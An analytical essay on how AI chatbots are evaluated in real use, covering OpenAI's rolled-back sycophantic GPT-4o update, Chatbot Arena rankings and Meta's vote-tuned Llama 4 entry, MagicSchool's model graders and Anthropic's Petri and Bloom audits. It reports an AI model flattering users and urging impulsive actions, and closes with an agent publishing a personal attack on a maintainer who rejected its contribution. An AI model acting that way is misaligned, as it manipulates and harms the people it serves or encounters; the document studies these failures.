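In most of the studies so far, researchers chose the questions, the answers and the graders. A company that releases a chatbot to millions of people has no reference labels for their conversations, and rarely learns what would have happened if it had graded the model differently. Case reports and field data therefore can't show how often a method works, but they can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for and show what developers do when their graders disagree.

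### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

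OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | "Generally looked good" |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No warning mentioned |
| User trial (A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | The users who tried it seemed to like it |
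| Expert testers | How the model felt in extended use | Some said it felt slightly off |

None of the automated evaluations that OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The expert testers didn't mention sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The numbers were good but a few people were uneasy, and OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

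People supplied the evidence that decided the launch, although the case is sometimes taken as a failure of automated testing that human judgement would have prevented. The user trial was an A/B test, which gives similar users different versions, so it had a control group. It probably measured correctly that users liked the new version, but it didn't measure whether the replies were good for them or whether they would still like such replies after a month. In its first account, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

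In training the update, OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial used the same kind of rating to judge the update, so it was a poor test of that part of the training. The expert testers' impressions were at least a separate source of evidence.

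It is harder to say how much weight those impressions deserved. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about the others. If some testers find every new version slightly off, their unease is a weak warning. The accounts also don't establish which change caused the flattery. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new reward.

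A dedicated test for flattery would probably have helped, even with an unreliable model grader. Suppose a grader correctly identifies 70% of flattering replies and 70% of ordinary ones, and an update raises the share of flattering replies from 10% to 30%. The grader's figure would rise from 34% to 42%. Both figures are too high, but about 600 replies from each version would usually be enough to detect the increase, provided the grader makes similar mistakes on both. This would cost very little. OpenAI's problem was the lack of such a test in its launch process, which a more accurate grader for its existing tests wouldn't have fixed.

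OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to that process and treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good and the only evidence is qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers test new versions early. Early testing by volunteers brings in more human feedback, but written descriptions of what bothers them provide different information from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

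### How votes on Chatbot Arena become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now just Arena, runs what is in effect a permanent user trial for the whole industry, based on visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. A simple win rate would reward models that happened to face weak opponents, so the site fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a score such that:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

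The formula finds the scores that best fit all the votes together. It can rank two models that were never compared directly by using their results against shared opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this approach assumes that the comparisons are a fair sample, that preferences are roughly transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C), and that a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other.

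The differences at the top of the ranking are now so small that knowing which model is first barely helps a reader predict which they would prefer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 led in the first week of September 2026 with 1507 points, give or take 5, from about 27,000 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 1505. By the formula, a model with a two-point lead is expected to win 50.3% of the time. The leader would be expected to beat the model in twentieth place, which had 1482 points, about 54% of the time.

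### The best of 27 private versions

Singh and colleagues examined about two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site without having to publish the results. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Google had 10 in the period the researchers tracked, and academic laboratories had none.

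Picking the best of several versions can raise a model's score in two ways, and distinguishing them makes the argument that followed easier to understand.

Luck is one reason the best of several submitted models can score too high. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Chance often produces a gap of that size, but four other models ranked between the two copies. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Votes cast after the best copy is chosen aren't affected by the choice, so they gradually remove this advantage. If the model collects four new votes for every old one, an excess of 20 points falls to about 4.

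The other explanation is that the versions really differ, and the company finds out which one Arena's visitors like best. New votes don't remove this advantage, because they come from the same kind of visitor. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model that had both done well in their own tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them, though some of that gap may be luck.

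Arena objected to several of the findings in a public reply. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as votes accumulate. It pointed out that the study's much larger gains came from a simulation, whose results depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. This criticism is fair, since the study reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. On gains from real differences between versions, Arena replied that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

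That last reply is right only if "best" means preferred by Arena's visitors. The score measures the right thing for a company that wants to please those visitors, but it may have become less useful to someone choosing a model to check contracts, because the companies have now used it to select their models.

The two sides also disagreed about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, and that some companies' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while one small company's models peaked at 3.3%. Arena answered that it shows leading models more often to improve the experience for visitors, and that open models made up 40.9% of its data. The study's figures for models with public weights and for fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides disagreed less about the share of open models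 than the exchange suggests.

Access to Arena data could matter a great deal. When the researchers raised its share of a small model's training data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is graded by a model rather than by human voters. ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's, but a model tuned on Arena data might not improve as much with human voters.

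Most of the researchers behind the study worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They say Cohere began the research after noticing that its own model appeared less often than others. Arena, in turn, was defending its own product. Outsiders could check much of the argument because the site publishes part of its data.

### Two versions of Llama 4

The Llama 4 episode of April 2025 comes fairly close to an experiment. Meta had promoted the Arena score of "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" but released a different model to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the promoted version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the answers, and added the public version to its site. The Decoder (2025) reported that the public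 version ranked 32nd by 12 April.

The same kind of voters on the same website had therefore judged two versions of one model very differently. This is good evidence that a developer can tune a model for votes. It doesn't show that the tuned version was worse, since nobody published a comparison of their accuracy. The fall in rank also exaggerates the difference, because many models had nearly equal scores. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules didn't forbid testing customised versions, and Meta had labelled the model as experimental but hadn't said that its score didn't apply to the public model.

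By 2026 the operators had closed that gap. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a company that gets an early score to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the score. A privately tested model gets a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after release, which addresses the advantage from a lucky early score. Arena also lists its retired models publicly, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models while listing only 47 as retired.

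Companies can still test several private versions of a model and withdraw them before the results are final. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit of perhaps three at a time and for every score to be published. Without those changes, companies can select the version that voters like best.

Arena has become a large business, and its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October it raised money at a valuation of $3.1 billion and released an "Alignment Index", meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena now measures factuality and the abilities of AI agents as well as preferences, according to the same report. The companies Arena ranks are natural customers for its paid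 service, which is a reason to want its data open to inspection.

Millions of votes make a score precise, but most visitors have no reason to check the answers they vote on. An answer with a mistake like the one in the warm Berlin Wall reply can therefore still win.

### Why rare failures produce mostly false alarms

Unlike a leaderboard, a company monitoring its own product needs to find the few bad answers among many good ones. If a grader caught 90% of bad answers and wrongly flagged only 1% of good ones, it would still flag nearly 1,000 good answers in a set of 100,000.

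| How common bad answers are | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row, but a smaller share of its flags are correct when there are fewer bad answers to catch and just as many good ones to misjudge. A developer who fixes most of a product's faults will therefore see its grader appear to get worse. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the rate of real failures, and few of the graders in the studies above come close to one false alarm in a thousand.

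Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe how model graders performed at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The graders check answers for problems such as mishandled crises, factual errors and undeserved praise, and staff read the flagged answers to decide whether to change the product. A separate system moderates students' chats in real time. Over six months, the graders made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined those failures and left 94% of them unconfirmed. The second model may have been wrong about some, but staff clearly couldn't assume that a flagged answer was a real failure.

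The graders could also change without warning. One day, the share of answers that passed the check for factual accuracy dropped from 97% to 11% because the supplier had upgraded the grading model. Staff spent time establishing that the product hadn't changed. Having the new grader mark a fixed set of old answers would quickly show that the grader was responsible, since the answers themselves would be the same. This simple check also works for a new team of human raters.

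### How MagicSchool cut its false alarms

The company made three kinds of change to 21 graders.

It ran most graders several times on each answer, up to five, and counted a failure only if every run agreed. It chose a model for each grader, for example GPT-5.4 for checking maths and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for judging tone. It also made the rubrics more lenient, so that graders should pass an answer if its fault was debatable or affected only a small part of the text. The old sycophancy rubric, for instance, could fail an answer for containing three phrases of praise, so it failed replies that praised something specific and then corrected a mistake, as a teacher might.

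Rohlfs and colleagues compared the old and new graders on 2,482 synthetic test cases. The old graders raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. The new ones raised 88, of which 43 (49%) were correct. The share of cases flagged by a grader for shallow reasoning fell from 55% to 0.1%.

This is a large improvement, but the 49% needs some unpacking. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 came from two graders that look for malformed and cut-off text. These are real faults, but they need little judgement, and an ordinary program could probably find many of them. Among the other 19 graders, which include all the ones for safety and tone, only 13 of 58 flags were correct, or 22%. All 20 flags from the grader for incomplete answers were wrong. (One caption in the paper counts those 20 as correct, but that would make at least 50 correct flags, more than the total of 43.)

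The old and new flags were also checked differently. People reviewed all 88 new flags but used fixed rules to dismiss some of the 4,002 old ones, and may have dismissed some correct flags that way. The company tuned its graders on the same test cases, so they may do less well on new ones. Because it made all three changes together, it is unclear from the figures which of them caused the improvement.

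Repeating the grading removes only some false alarms. The third row of the table above has 90 correct flags and 999 false alarms. Suppose the grader wrongly fails 200 of those 999 answers every time and the rest about half the time. Requiring two more failures would remove three-quarters of the second group but none of the first. About 400 false alarms would remain, and 18% of the flags would be correct. Removing the first group requires changing the rubric or the model.

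### What the quieter graders might miss

Each of these changes makes it easier for a bad answer to pass. If a grader spots a certain fault 80% of the time, five runs will all spot it only 33% of the time. To guard against this, Rohlfs and colleagues tested the graders on 570 deliberately severe failures, which people had reviewed to confirm they were unambiguous. The new graders caught all of them, including some that the old graders had missed.

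That result is reassuring about blatant failures, but these cases were also synthetic. Each grader had only 12 to 79 of them, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. Some of the models that wrote the cases also served as graders, and might recognise such cases more easily than real exchanges between students and chatbots. Above all, the test did not cover moderate failures, which the softer rubrics were more likely to let through. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They argue that wasted attention was the bigger problem for their purposes, and that the same settings would be wrong for a system that has to block harmful messages immediately.

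People can find failures that passed only by reading answers that passed. If they read 3,000 of these answers and find nothing wrong, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are bad. At three minutes each, that takes 150 hours. MagicSchool records the cases where repeated runs disagreed, which would be a sensible place to start.

Another way to measure misses is to plant faults in otherwise realistic work. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) did this with records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the planted faults overall, but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A majority vote of model graders caught 87% of the faults, and a program that checked each step against fixed rules caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, because they missed different faults. A developer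 who acts on a flag from either one will also get the false alarms of both.

### What developers do now

Developers mostly give models the work that involves a lot of text or a long list of rules. OpenAI, for example, has used GPT-5 Thinking to grade compliance with the *Model Spec*. In Anthropic's tools, models also produce the conversations to be graded. With Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One model then plays the user and simulates any tools, the model under test responds over many turns, and a third model scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Anthropic has used this kind of audit for the system cards (safety reports) it publishes with new models.

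Bloom followed in December 2025. It takes a description of a single behaviour and generates many situations to measure how often that behaviour occurs. To validate the grading, Anthropic's researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was next at 0.75.

A correlation of 0.86 is high, but it comes from only 40 transcripts, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.93. The transcripts also covered several behaviours, with too few of each to show whether the grader was weak on one of them, as Huang and colleagues found for flattery. A grader that scored every transcript a point too high would have the same correlation, but it would overstate how often a model's score for a behaviour reaches a threshold, which Bloom also reports.

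Both tools search for problems in invented situations. Anthropic (2026) similarly describes its findings on the misbehaviour of AI agents as the result of actively looking for it under controlled conditions. Such a search can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but the measured rate depends on which situations the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use.

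People still do the grading when the standard is professional skill, as in GDPval, or general impression, as in OpenAI's hands-on testing. Developers also have people review cases that models flag or graders disagree on. This division of labour is efficient because it uses people's time where a verdict is most likely to be wrong or important.

Having people check a model grader's results works less well for faults that no grader flags. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 bad ones, and a model grader catches 700. The other 300 are among about 990,000 that passed. If people check 1,000 of those at random, they will find no bad ones about three times in four, and may conclude that the grader misses nothing. They would have to read about 10,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking cases where graders disagree won't reveal mistakes that the graders share either.

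Graders also can't detect some faults from the text they receive. To keep the input short, many of MagicSchool's graders receive only the answer, without the student's question or the earlier conversation. Such a grader can detect that an answer is full of praise, but not whether the student's work deserved it.

Developers still learn of faults like these partly from the people who encounter them. Anthropic mentions a volunteer maintainer of a widely used programming library who rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published an article attacking him personally. An evaluation that tested only whether the agent's code worked would have missed this behavior.
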